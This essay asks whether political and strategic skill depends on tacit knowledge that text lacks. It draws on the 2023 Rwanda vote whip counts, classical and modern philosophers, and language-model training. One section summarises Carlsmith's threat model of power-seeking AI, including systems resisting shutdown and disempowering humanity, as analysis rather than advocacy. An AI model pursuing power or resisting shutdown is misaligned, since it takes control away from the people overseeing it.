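# Does political and strategic skill depend on tacit knowledge that text does not contain?

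## What is the claim, and where does it come up?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has stated in words, rules or figures. Political skill, the ability to gain, keep and use power over other people's decisions, seems largely tacit. Politicians learn it on the job, from older colleagues and their own mistakes, and many struggle to say afterwards what they learned. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued over whether anyone can learn it from books. The dispute has taken a new form because companies now train language models, AI systems that predict text, on more writing about power than any person could read in a lifetime. According to one argument, such a system would know a great deal about power but be bad at gaining it.

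### A whip and a vote

On 12 December 2023 the British government had to decide whether to go ahead with a vote that it might lose. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives had introduced a bill to revive their plan for sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and several groups of their own MPs disliked the bill. The BBC (2023) reported that afternoon that the whips, the MPs whose job is to deliver their party's votes, could go ahead or could pull the vote if they lacked the numbers, though Sunak's allies said that pulling it had been ruled out. Pulling the vote would have given the government a little more time but somewhat weakened the prime minister's authority. Losing would have ended the bill, because a government cannot put the same bill to the Commons twice in one session.

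Anyone could work out how many Conservative rebels it would take to defeat the bill. Faulkner, Preskey and colleagues (2023), in the BBC's live coverage of the vote, reported that it would take 29 Conservative votes against, 57 abstentions, or some mixture of the two. The government had a working majority of 56. Each Conservative vote against the bill reduced that margin by two and each abstention reduced it by one, so the bill would fall if 2r + a exceeded 56, where r is the number of Conservatives voting against and a is the number abstaining. About ten minutes before voting began, the chairman of one right-wing faction announced that five groups of Conservative MPs could not support the bill and that most of their members would abstain.

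The government then won by 313 votes to 269. No Conservative voted against, and 37 did not vote, about 24 of them by choice. Someone who had known in advance that 37 Conservatives would not vote would have expected a majority of 19. The actual majority was 44, so MPs outside the party must also have stayed away or sided with the government. Outsiders can easily misread absences, as The Independent's *The nightmare of counting MPs before big votes in the Commons* explains. One MP missed a Brexit vote because his wife was giving birth, and the published result looks the same as it would if he had stayed away in protest.

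The whips knew things that a careful reader of the newspapers did not. Simon Hart, the chief whip at the time, described some of this knowledge in an interview for the Hansard Society's podcast series *Whipping Yarns* (2025). Journalists would ring up with news of, say, 60 rebels. Hart would ask Stuart Anderson, a colleague who kept the office's spreadsheet, and Anderson might put the maximum at 16. After the vote, Anderson's count was typically out by one or two. His figures came from a network of informants. Hart writes in *‘You might very well think that’* that each junior whip looks after 15 to 25 MPs and has to know what they are thinking and planning at all hours.

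Some of this advantage is explicit knowledge, not tacit, and is simply private. An outsider who obtained the whips' spreadsheet of voting intentions would close that part of the gap at once. The judgement behind the spreadsheet is harder to pass on. Somebody had to decide which of the MPs threatening to rebel meant it, and Hart recalls some who made a lot of noise but whose threats the whips were fairly confident would come to nothing. He also credits his more experienced colleagues with knowing when to panic and when not to, but he gives no rule for making either judgement.

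MPs talked to the whips because the whips had standing, meaning the trust, favours owed, reputation and office that make others cooperate with a particular person. Insight alone would not have given an outsider that standing. Standing also declines with use. According to Hart, a chief whip is never as powerful as on the first day.

Whatever skill political insiders have, it only improves their odds of judging correctly. When Hart's office tried to guess how many Conservative MPs had secretly asked for a vote of no confidence in Sunak, its worst case was 22, and the true figure seems to have been nearer 13. Bale's review of Hart's published diaries, *Ungovernable. The Political Diaries of a Chief Whip, by Simon Hart*, picks out worse misjudgements. Hart accepted the MP Lee Anderson's assurances that he would not defect to Reform UK just before Anderson defected, and at first thought the scandal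 over lockdown parties in Downing Street was not resonating with the public.

Outsiders don't always learn the truth afterwards, either. The government looked desperate when it flew its climate minister home from a summit in Dubai for the Rwanda vote. But the Herald reported a suggestion that the vote had never been close and that the flight was a ploy to impress wavering MPs, and the public record fits either explanation.

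### The argument in five steps

The argument about text and power generalises from cases like this one. Laid out in full, it runs:

1. Gaining and keeping power takes skill.
2. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge.
3. That knowledge is not in text.
4. A learner that has only text cannot reconstruct it.
5. Such a learner cannot get it in another way.

Therefore a mind trained on text will be poor at gaining power.

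The conclusion follows only if all five steps are true, though it could still be true for some other reason, such as a lack of standing. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole chain a probability of about one third (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The claim also depends on what "much" and "poor" mean. If "much" of the skill means a fifth of it, the learner has little more than a handicap. "Poor" could mean worse than a chief whip or worse than the average citizen, which are very different predictions.

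Different kinds of evidence bear on the different claims. The rival to the claim that power requires skill is that power comes mostly from office, numbers and luck. One can test this by holding those fixed and seeing whether some people still do better. Evans (2011), in *Growing the Vote*, tried something close to this for the US House of Representatives between 1955 and 2002. Party leaders in the House run whip counts, which are private polls that sort their members before a big vote into yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no and no. Evans tested how well three things predicted the number of votes the majority party got from its own members: support on the whip count, the size of the party, and who the whip was. Early support and party size both mattered. Tom DeLay, the Republican whip of the late 1990s, seemed to add votes beyond that, as did the Democrats Tony Coelho and William Gray,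 who each held the post for half of 1989. However, no individual whip's effect was statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, and with so few whips to compare, this is weak evidence either way.

Whether the skill is tacit depends on what practitioners can state, but asking them is of limited use. The interviewers invited Hart to explain the "usual channels", the behind-the-scenes liaison that gets a government's bills onto the parliamentary timetable. He replied that in some ways he could not explain how it works, and that this was why it works. He then explained it rather well, including who needs to know the deadlines and when the House of Lords should expect the bill. People who say they cannot describe what they do may never have tried. A better test is whether a newcomer who follows an expert's stated rules performs anything like the expert.

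Testing the claim that text lacks this knowledge requires a search of what people have written down, and that search should cover more than advice. A precept is a general rule about how to act, such as Hart's advice that a chief whip must never flap. A trace is a record left by practice itself, such as a letter, a transcript or the log of a negotiation. Precepts like Hart's convey little. Traces are more plentiful than one might expect in such a secretive trade. Evans collected about 30,000 pages of whip records from the archived papers of former congressional leaders. In Britain, Bale places Hart's book alongside earlier ones by two other members of the whips' office, Tim Renton and Gyles Brandreth, and Lyons (2025), in *The punishing life of a chief whip*, calls Hart's the first diaries published by a former chief whip.

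Such records can omit important information. For some years Evans found no counts at all. In the 1960s several southern delegations, especially Texas, gave their own leaders only totals and withheld the names. The most revealing gap involves what Evans calls the "if needed" vote. A member answers no, or leaning no, each time the whips ask, then switches when the leaders say shortly before the vote that the result may depend on it. Because these promises usually come late, the whips seldom wrote them down, and Evans found only 94 clear cases in the completed counts. Yet a leader deciding whether to go ahead with a bill or pull it would want to know how many of the noes would switch if needed.

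A learner might still be able to fill a gap in the record, so reconstruction is a separate claim. Many of these members appear as a no on the count and a yes in the published vote. Someone who compared enough counts with enough votes could work out that some refusals are conditional, and perhaps get a sense of whose. Researchers can test whether language models recover unstated skill from such traces by giving a model the situation as it stood before a decision and comparing its judgement with that of practitioners, or with what happened next.

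### What "trained on text" means in 2026

The last step, that the learner has no other way to get the knowledge, depends on how developers build language models. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples, and each time it predicts the next piece of text badly, an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that it would do slightly better. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has not been trained for a particular task. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model gives an answer or takes a series of actions, a person or an automatic checker scores the result, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Automatic checkers are easiest to build for mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer.

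The phrase "a mind trained on text" describes the models of 2020 better than those of 2026. Pretraining now often includes pictures and sound as well as text. Developers also use the 2026 models as agents, connecting them to web browsers, memory and other software and letting them pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

David Hugh-Jones defends the argument in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Wyclif's Dust. He starts from the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi drew and the sociologist Harry Collins later refined. He thinks that every job probably depends on both, and that the tacit share is especially large in physical work and in dealing with people, as in negotiation, sales and management. He grants that text can teach some tacit knowledge. For example, someone who reads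 an internet forum for long enough will develop a feel for its culture without being able to spell it out. But he thinks text probably leaves much of it out.

Hugh-Jones argues that a model would have to learn the rest by practice, through reinforcement learning, and that this practice may not carry over from one setting to another. He asks whether the tacit skills of a town planner in Leeds would serve a planner in Bristol. He expects AI to master fields one at a time, for the same reason that people spend years specialising. This claim is weaker than the five-step argument and easier to defend. It implies that political skill will arrive late in AI systems, perhaps after much expensive training on political tasks in particular, but it gives no reason to think that they will never acquire it.

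### Knowing about power and getting it

Whether books can teach statecraft matters to anyone who trains diplomats or ministers. In AI, the question comes up in forecasts of which jobs machines will learn to do, such as Hugh-Jones's. It also comes up, with higher stakes, in arguments about whether AI systems could take power from people.

The best-known careful version of that worry is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith put the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The systems that concern him have advanced capabilities, use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and are strategically aware. By his definition, a planning system is strategically aware if it understands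 the world well enough to work out, fairly accurately, what would follow from getting and keeping various kinds of power over people and the world around them.

Carlsmith adds that this comes in degrees. As a rough standard, the system should be able to predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does not qualify because it models only the game. A text predictor that models politics very well would qualify only if it used that model to make plans.

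Strategic awareness means knowing what power would bring. Carlsmith puts the ability to get power in a separate category, advanced capabilities, which a system has if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include political strategy and persuasion. A model with strategic awareness might correctly describe everything a prime minister stands to gain from winning a vote and still misjudge which rebels are bluffing. The argument from tacit knowledge is about the ability to get power. It hardly applies to strategic awareness, because historians, journalists and politicians have written at length, and explicitly, about what power does for those who hold it.

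The argument applies to only some advanced capabilities. Carlsmith's examples also include hacking, engineering and scientific research, and a system needs to excel at only some of them. A system with no feel for the mood of a parliamentary party might still gain power by breaking into computers or inventing something that everyone wants. The argument is strongest where power depends on winning other people's cooperation. Even in those cases, knowledge may not be the main thing that an AI system lacks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama have both questioned how far intelligence alone brings power.

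## Why did philosophers and generals doubt that statecraft can be learned from books?

In Athens in the fifth century BC, travelling teachers called sophists charged young men for lessons in how to succeed in public life. Many Athenians doubted that the sophists could teach this, and in the following century so did Plato and Aristotle. Soldiers and political theorists have since raised similar doubts about handbooks of war and government. They argue, fairly convincingly, that skill in politics and war cannot be reduced to rules. The further claim that nobody could learn such skill from text is much less secure.

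### The statesmen's sons

In Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, Socrates asks the politician Anytus who could teach a young man to manage a household or a city. Anytus rejects the sophists, though he admits he has never met one, and says any Athenian gentleman would do better. Socrates then asks why the greatest of them failed with their own sons. Themistocles had his son taught to stand upright on horseback and throw a javelin. Pericles made his two sons unrivalled horsemen. Another leading politician, Thucydides (not the historian), had his two sons trained as wrestlers, and they became the best in Athens. The fathers could have taught their sons statesmanship for free, yet Socrates finds no sign that any of the sons matched his father.

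He draws a conclusion about what statesmen have in their heads:

1. People can teach whatever is knowledge.
2. Whatever people can teach has teachers and pupils.
3. Statesmanship has neither, since the sophists' claim to teach it is doubtful and the great statesmen could not pass it on.
4. So statesmanship is not knowledge.
5. Good statesmen nevertheless guide their cities well, and only knowledge or true opinion makes anyone a good guide.

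Therefore statesmen act on true opinion.

Socrates explains the difference between knowledge and correct opinion with the road to Larisa, a town in Thessaly. A man who has never travelled the road but has a correct opinion about the way will guide others as well as a man who knows it from having made the journey. But he will keep that opinion only if he works out why it is true. Socrates compares such opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless their owners tied them down. On this account, statesmen resemble diviners, who say many true things but "know not what they say".

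This argument is about teaching, and it gives little reason to doubt that someone could learn statecraft by reading. The man who has never been to Larisa could have got his correct opinion from a map. Similarly, someone who learned enough correct opinions about politics from books could guide a city as well as Pericles did, for as long as the opinions held. Plato also allows that a statesman might be able to teach his skill. Socrates says that if a statesman who could make statesmen of others ever appeared, he would be like the prophet Tiresias among the dead in Homer, the only one with understanding among shadows.

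The sons' failure to match their fathers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that one Athenian in a thousand became a leading statesman, and that lessons from a great father made a son twenty times as likely to become one. Each son would still have a 98% chance of falling short, and the chance that all six sons Socrates names would fall short is about 89% (0.98 to the sixth power). So Socrates would probably have seen all six fall short whether such teaching worked very well or not at all.

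Aristotle uses the same evidence in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* and adds to it. Doctors and painters teach the arts they practise. In politics, the sophists claim to teach the art without practising it, and the politicians who practise it do not write or speak about how they do it. The politicians have not made statesmen of their sons or friends either, although they could have left their cities nothing better than this skill. Aristotle concludes that politicians work more by ability and experience than by thought, and that anyone who wants to understand politics needs experience too.

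But the sons of Themistocles and Pericles grew up with masters of statecraft. If the skill could be learned by living with someone who had it, they were better placed than anyone to learn it. Their failure to learn it is therefore as much evidence against learning at a master's side as against learning from lessons and books, unless a boy had to watch his father in the assembly and not just at home.

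### What a general rule leaves out

Aristotle makes a better argument in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he discusses practical wisdom (phronesis), the ability to judge well what to do in a particular case. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. People always act in particular cases, so they have to recognise the particulars as well as know the general truth.

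Recognising particulars takes experience, which takes time. Aristotle observes that young people become good geometers and mathematicians, but nobody expects to find a young man with practical wisdom. A clever boy can grasp mathematical objects at once because they are abstractions. The principles of subjects like physics come from experience, and the young "have no conviction" about them but "merely use the proper language".

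In *Book 10* he applies this to books. The medical textbooks of his day did more than list treatments. They sorted patients into classes and explained how to treat each class. Aristotle thought that such books helped experienced doctors and were worthless to everyone else. He says the same about law. The sophists believed that a man could become a legislator by collecting well-regarded laws and choosing the best, as though the choosing took no judgement. The argument runs:

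1. Acting well requires general truths and also the ability to recognise which of them the present case falls under.
2. That ability comes from long experience of particular cases.
3. A book gives its reader only more general statements, even when it sorts cases into classes.

Therefore a reader without experience will not act well on what he has read.

Aristotle hedges this conclusion by saying that inexperienced readers of constitutions may come to understand such matters better, and that a few may have good judgement by nature. He then says he will study the constitutions that he and his colleagues have collected to find out what preserves and what destroys states. He evidently thought that a reader with some judgement could learn a good deal from records.

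Practical wisdom is also not quite the same as political skill. Aristotle separates it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Cleverness is admirable when the goal is noble and mere smartness when it is bad, whereas practical wisdom requires being good. Political skill is closer to cleverness because it can serve any end. Some of Aristotle's reasons for distrusting books therefore don't apply to it, in particular his view that arguments cannot improve people who were not brought up with good habits. His point about particulars still applies, because a schemer has to recognise the moment to strike just as a good ruler has to recognise the moment to be lenient.

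Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who had fought against Napoleon, reached similar conclusions about generals in *On War*. He had read a generation of theorists who wanted war to be a science and built their systems on things they could measure. One school reduced strategy to bringing superior numbers to a certain point at a certain time, another to feeding the troops, and one author reduced it to the angle between an army and its base of supply. Clausewitz thought some of their analysis had value but that their rules were useless.

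He gives several reasons. The outcome in war depends on courage, fear and hatred, which vary between people and in the same person from day to day. The enemy also reacts, and a theory that deals only with classes of events can't predict how a particular enemy will respond to a particular move. And the commander's information is so poor that he plans as if in twilight or fog. Earlier in the book, he uses the word "friction" for the many small hindrances, such as rain that delays a battalion, that make real war different from war on paper. He credits good commanders with a quick eye (coup d'œil), the ability to see immediately a truth that others would miss or reach only after long reflection.

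Clausewitz holds that rules work fairly well in the lower ranks, where a soldier faces fewer choices and can see most of what matters. They become less useful with each promotion, and a commander-in-chief has to rely almost entirely on talent. For the same reason, he thinks a theory of tactics (how to conduct the fighting) is easier to construct than a theory of strategy (how to use battles to bring about peace).

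Yet Clausewitz wrote a long book for people who wanted to learn about war. He thought theory should analyse the means and ends of war and test the analysis against military history. It then educates the future commander's judgement but does "not accompany him to the field of battle", just as a tutor does not lead a pupil by the hand all his life. The commander must have absorbed what he studied so completely that he can draw on it for a decision at any moment. An architect can calculate the strength of a pier with a formula that he did not discover and barely thinks about, but a general cannot work this way because events move too fast and the enemy keeps changing them. Clausewitz adds that onlookers attribute such a general's ease to natural talent, when observation and study helped to form it.

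Clausewitz thinks that a commander needs to know rather little, which in his view explains why men from quite different occupations have so often risen quickly to high command and done well there. The commander does need to know, among other things, the characters of leading statesmen and the habits, feelings and faults of his men, and he can learn those only by observing people. Even so, the speed of such careers fits badly with the idea that strategic skill always takes decades of practice.

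Two twentieth-century writers moved the argument from war to politics and government. In his 1957 radio talk "Political Judgement", the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin asked what Bismarck knew that the Habsburg emperor Joseph II, whose subjects resisted many of his reforms, did not. Joseph was probably better read than Bismarck. Berlin answered that Bismarck could see a mass of shifting, overlapping details as one situation and sense what would work in it. He argued that no science of politics could supply this ability, because a science deals with what situations have in common and a statesman needs to grasp what is peculiar to one of them.

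The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), called a similar ability metis, the Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus. Scott was explaining why grand state projects, such as collective farms and planned cities, so often failed the people who lived with them. A ship's captain can cross an ocean using general principles of navigation but takes on a local pilot to enter a harbour. Scott argued that war, diplomacy and politics demand even more metis than sailing because they involve opponents who try to outwit each other.

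Scott's examples show that knowledge can be particular without being hard to write down. In one story he tells, Native Americans advised European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This advice fits into one sentence, and it works better than any fixed date in an almanac because it follows the local spring. Much of what a harbour pilot knows about rocks and shoals likewise appears on a good chart. When books lack this type of knowledge, it is usually because nobody recorded it.

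### Cooks, painters and new princes

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott made the fullest modern case against learning statecraft from books in *Rationalism in Politics* (1947). He holds that every skilled activity involves two sorts of knowledge. Technical knowledge can be stated precisely as rules, like those in the Highway Code or a cookery book. Practical knowledge exists only in use and cannot be put into rules. Good cooks, scientists, diplomats and military commanders need both. A doctor, for example, needs practical knowledge to diagnose a patient as well as to reassure them.

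Oakeshott's concept of practical knowledge is narrower than tacit knowledge, because it excludes anything a person could state but never has. In his essay, he criticizes the Rationalist, his name for someone who thinks all knowledge is technical and therefore treats government as a branch of engineering.

He argues that political skill always includes practical knowledge, which resists formulation. Since an author can put into a book only what he can formulate, a reader learns the technique but not the practical knowledge. That knowledge "can neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired", and the only way to acquire it is through continuous contact with a master who is constantly practising. A pianist who studies with a master picks up artistry along with technique, and a young scientist picks up a sense of when the technique is leading him astray, often without either being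 able to say exactly what he has acquired.

In a passage republished in 2015 as *Rationalism in Education*, Oakeshott complains that technical schools are replacing apprenticeship. He says these schools teach only technique, and that their training remains insoluble until it is immersed "in the acid of practice".

Oakeshott thought the same thing had happened in politics long before. Hereditary rulers grew up among people who governed, but the new princes of Renaissance Italy had seized power without that upbringing, and Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* for one of them. Oakeshott considered the book a crib, like the translation a schoolboy uses to get through a Latin lesson without learning Latin. Hanna Pitkin notes in *The Roots of Conservatism*, a critical essay on his thought, that he expected new nations without political traditions to adopt ready-made ideologies in the same way. Oakeshott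 did excuse Machiavelli, who understood the limits of his maxims and offered the prince his services as well as the book.

The charge is fair when applied to Machiavelli's maxims. He advises that a prince is safer being feared than loved if he cannot be both, but the prince still has to judge when fear is about to turn into hatred. *The Prince* also tells, in some detail, how Cesare Borgia and others won and lost their states, and a reader might learn something from those stories that Machiavelli never managed to put in a maxim.

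According to *Conservatism in Britain* (1957), Oakeshott also holds that practical knowledge is always particular, so no general political skill serves equally well in different countries or ages. He thinks this knowledge passes from parent to child and may take two or three generations to mature. The example of Pericles, whose sons did not acquire his skill, counts against the claim about parents. The claim about particularity resembles David Hugh-Jones's doubt about the town planner from Leeds. Taken strictly, it would make old books useless to a politician, but it would also make old colleagues useless, since their experience comes from earlier parliaments. New MPs do learn from old ones, so skill must carry over to some extent, and cases in books could convey some of it too.

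### Judgement as a shield

People in power have an interest in the idea that their skill cannot be put into words. If it can't, a minister can dismiss outsiders who ask for his reasons, and can reject those who want his job because they lack the right upbringing. Anytus, who later helped to prosecute Socrates, is an early example. When Socrates presses him on the statesmen's failure to pass their virtue on to their sons, he loses his temper and remarks that in Athens it is easier to do men harm than good.

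Oakeshott's own examples give grounds for the suspicion. His list of projects inspired by Rationalism includes votes for women, the Education Act of 1944, and a civil service whose members have no qualifications "other than their personal abilities". All three let in people whom the existing tradition had kept out.

Colin Falck reviewed Oakeshott's collected essays for New Left Review in 1963 and took them seriously as a philosophical defence of traditional ways of life. He also found plain conservative prejudice in them, including a general dislike of "the illiterate and the half-baked". He pointed out that Oakeshott's term "rationalism" covers virtually any philosophy that chooses its goals independently and pursues them against traditional, unreflective ways of behaving. Objecting to all such philosophies requires a claim about goals, and the cookery book example supports only a claim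 about knowledge. Someone who has spent thirty years in parliament may have all the practical knowledge Oakeshott valued and still want to change the institution completely.

Pitkin also objects that Oakeshott's appeal to tradition helps only people who already have a healthy tradition and a decent place in it. She takes the case of a colony whose borders ignore the older tribal ones, and asks whether Oakeshott would advise it to cling to the empire or go back to the tribes. She further objects that when things go wrong, he blames people for abandoning their tradition and never considers that they may have followed it faithfully and found that it did not work.

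Anyone who praises political judgement can use the same trick, crediting leaders with judgement when they win and denying they had it when they lose. To avoid this circular reasoning, one has to identify the people with good judgement before the results come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) makes the related point that showing the limits of rules does not show that experience and judgement are infallible, which they clearly are not. Even a poor rule may do better than a confident expert, though we cannot work out how often from Oakeshott's distinction.

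The doctrine can suit the powerful and still be true. It also doesn't always suit them. Scott credited metis to peasant farmers and used the idea to criticize the planners who gave them orders. But the objection is a further reason to discount a politician's report that nobody could explain his craft, since he has little to gain from trying.

### From "no rules" to "no text"

Even if these writers are right that no set of rules captures political skill, they need a further premise to conclude that it cannot be learned from books. Oakeshott supplies one when he says that an artist who writes about his art writes only about its technique. That may be true of books about an art, but libraries also hold speeches, letters, minutes, diaries, trial transcripts and histories. Someone who has read thousands of these may come to judge a new case well without being able to say how, and without having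 read a rule for it.

Oakeshott's own examples show how this can happen. He lists the ability to write a great sonnet among the things that technique alone does not provide, but sonnets are text, and poets have learned to write them largely by reading those of people they never met. He says that a chess player gets style and insight from a master, yet chess players have long studied other people's printed games. He remarks that a painter has already said in his pictures what he leaves out of his writings, "and he knows no other way of saying it". Students copy such pictures long after the painter is dead. Some political work is also made of words, such as speeches, dispatches and treaty drafts. Other parts leave few words behind, such as a chat in a corridor or a decision to say nothing.

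Most of these writers' doubts do not rule out learning statecraft from text, and some of their arguments support the possibility. For Plato, statesmen need only correct opinions, whatever the source. Berlin thought that successful statesmen share their special understanding with the great psychological novelists, which would mean that at least some of it is already on paper, though Joseph II shows that a man can read a great deal without acquiring it. Scott's examples of pilots and farmers show that useful knowledge is often local, which is a reason to go and collect it. Clausewitz expects study to form judgement, provided that the student absorbs what he reads and does not carry it into battle as a list. A language model technically meets that condition, because pretraining changes the model itself rather than providing a manual to consult, but this does not show that the model acquires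 good judgement.

Aristotle considered books of cases as well as books of rules. Collections of laws record what statesmen actually made, but he still thought them useless to people who could not judge them. Whoever wrote a case down had already decided what mattered in it. A history of the Rwanda vote can report that several Conservative MPs threatened to rebel and then only abstained. The whip who spoke to them beforehand had to pick out the signs of bluffing from everything else they said and did that week. The historian has already done that work, so the reader gets no practice at it. Aristotle describes the missing ability as a kind of perception, and says that experienced people judge correctly "because experience has given them an eye".

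This argument is serious, but it applies more to tidy case studies than to raw records, such as full transcripts, in which nobody has yet separated the important from the trivial. A reader can also get some practice in judging by hiding the ending of a case, predicting it, and checking. Aristotle says that "it is length of time that gives experience", which is true of people, who meet their cases one at a time. He had no reason to consider a learner that could go through more cases than anyone meets in a lifetime and be corrected on each. Some political situations also reach the person who must decide in words, as a letter or a briefing, so someone else has already done the perceiving for both the expert and the novice.

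Oakeshott asserts that people can acquire practical knowledge only through continuous contact with a master, as apprentices do, but he gives little argument that they could not acquire it from records. A stronger argument for his view is that an apprentice sees the whole working day, including the routine that everyone present takes for granted and so never writes down. American whips, for example, seldom wrote down "if needed" votes. Reading more books does not help if every author left out the same things.

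An apprentice also gets to try things and have someone correct him. This is probably the strongest point on Oakeshott's side, although it supports practice more than it supports masters or traditions, since an opponent who hits back can correct a beginner too. Here Clausewitz's remarks about the enemy's reaction count against books after all. The record of a negotiation or a campaign shows only how the other side responded to the moves somebody made. A practitioner who wonders about a different move can try it next time, while a reader has to infer the response from cases in which someone made that move against different people and in different circumstances.

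## What kinds of knowledge can be missing from text?

Suppose an MP is plotting to replace her party's leader and wants to know whether a colleague, Owen, will support her. He may have told her this morning that he is wavering, or she may sense it from how long he takes to answer. Or she may be the one person who could change his mind, because he owes her his seat. No book contains any of this. An outsider could learn that Owen is wavering from a leaked message, but learning to notice hesitation might take years, and no amount of study would make Owen owe the outsider a favour. The claim that political skill is not in text covers all three cases, and it is more plausible for some than for others.

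### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argues against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a truth and then acting on it. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him when he needs it, or because it does and he can't see how to apply it. So knowing how to play chess is different from knowing truths about it. Ryle's other examples of know-how include conducting battles and persuading juries.

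Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose that doing anything intelligently required first considering the right rule. People can consider rules well or badly, since a player can think of a maxim that does not suit the position. To choose a maxim well, he would first have to consider a further rule about which maxims suit which positions, and to consider that rule well he would need another, so he could never begin. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle writes that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," by which he means that practice comes first and people extract the rules from it afterwards.

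This explains why a handbook of statecraft cannot make a statesman, but it makes "missing from text" a slightly misleading description of the problem. The stupid player lacks training, which for Ryle means exercises, with criticism to correct the learner and examples and precepts to inspire him. No further sentence would help the player, even though Ryle holds that one can always explain, at least in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed.

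Some of the exercises that teach a skill consist of text. Ryle lists literary style, along with tactics and scientific method, among the things that a teacher cannot simply tell a pupil. Language models write competently in many styles, and they learned to do so largely in pretraining, so at least one kind of know-how can come from text. Ryle might object that pretraining is drill rather than training in his sense. He says that drill teaches a circus seal to perform tricks automatically, while training teaches a recruit to think as he reads maps and to catch his own mistakes. We can find out which a learner has had by giving it a case unlike those it practised on.

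Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject Ryle's distinction and argue that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. She could learn that much by watching another cyclist, so they add that she must know it under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something to do and not just something to look at. They avoid Ryle's regress by denying that people must consider a fact before using it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone who knows that turning a knob will open a door just turns the knob, without first considering that fact.

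Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, replies that for any fact about an activity, it seems one could know the fact without knowing how to do the activity. For example, someone might know that a certain stroke is a way to swim but be unable to swim. Glick argues that practical modes of presentation do not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that philosophers also disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's regress.

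This dispute does little to settle what a learner can acquire from text alone. If know-how is knowledge of facts, as Stanley and Williamson argue, a good party whip may know that *this* is how to calm an angry colleague, where "this" refers to a manner that nobody has described. And a learner might build an ability through written exercises even if Ryle is right that know-how is an ability rather than knowledge of facts. One has to look at particular abilities and ask what stops people from writing them down.

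### More than we can tell

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Polanyi thought scientists depend on similar abilities, and that even the most explicit statement is useless without someone's unspoken ability to understand it.

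What people can tell also depends on how others ask. Polanyi mentions a police method for witnesses who cannot describe a suspect's face. The witness picks out the right features from a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the police assemble them into a fair likeness. Polanyi points out that the witness still cannot say how he matches the nose he remembers to the nose in the picture, but the police don't need to know this to produce the likeness.

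A researcher could use the same method with a whip. The whip might be unable to give a useful rule for spotting a bluff, but he could read records of a hundred conversations with rebels and mark whether each rebel was serious or bluffing. The marked records would be text, and they would contain information about his judgement that he could never have put into a memoir.

### Unsaid, bodily and collective

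In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins complains that Polanyi makes tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needs to be. The book divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what stops people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but has not been, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins first met it in the early 1970s, when he studied scientists who were trying to build a new gas laser, the TEA-laser. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes what went wrong. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally leave a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode was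 then so long that its inductance was too high and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short, and they could do this without understanding why it mattered. People only later described the difference in terms of inductance.

The "if needed" votes that American whips seldom wrote down are probably relational knowledge too, since anyone in the whips' office could have explained them to a visitor who knew to ask. Collins and Thorne argue that writing will never capture all such knowledge, because people keep inventing new practices and talk about them before they write about them. By that reasoning, even if every retired whip published a diary, the written record of politics would always be somewhat behind the practice.

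Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and the usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi stated the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A rider who starts to fall must steer into the fall along a curve. For a small lean of angle θ at speed v, the curvature must be gθ/v², where g is the strength of gravity. The formula does not help a beginner, because a bicycle topples too fast for him to do the calculation. Collins imagines cycling on the Moon, where weaker gravity would make the bicycle fall more slowly and give the rider more time to calculate. He infers that the difficulty comes from the nature of human bodies, and that scientists could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit.

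Politicians draw on somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, when they keep their voices steady while hecklers shout at them. A text may describe this skill, but reading about it won't teach it. A machine may have no nervousness to control, in which case it would not need the skill.

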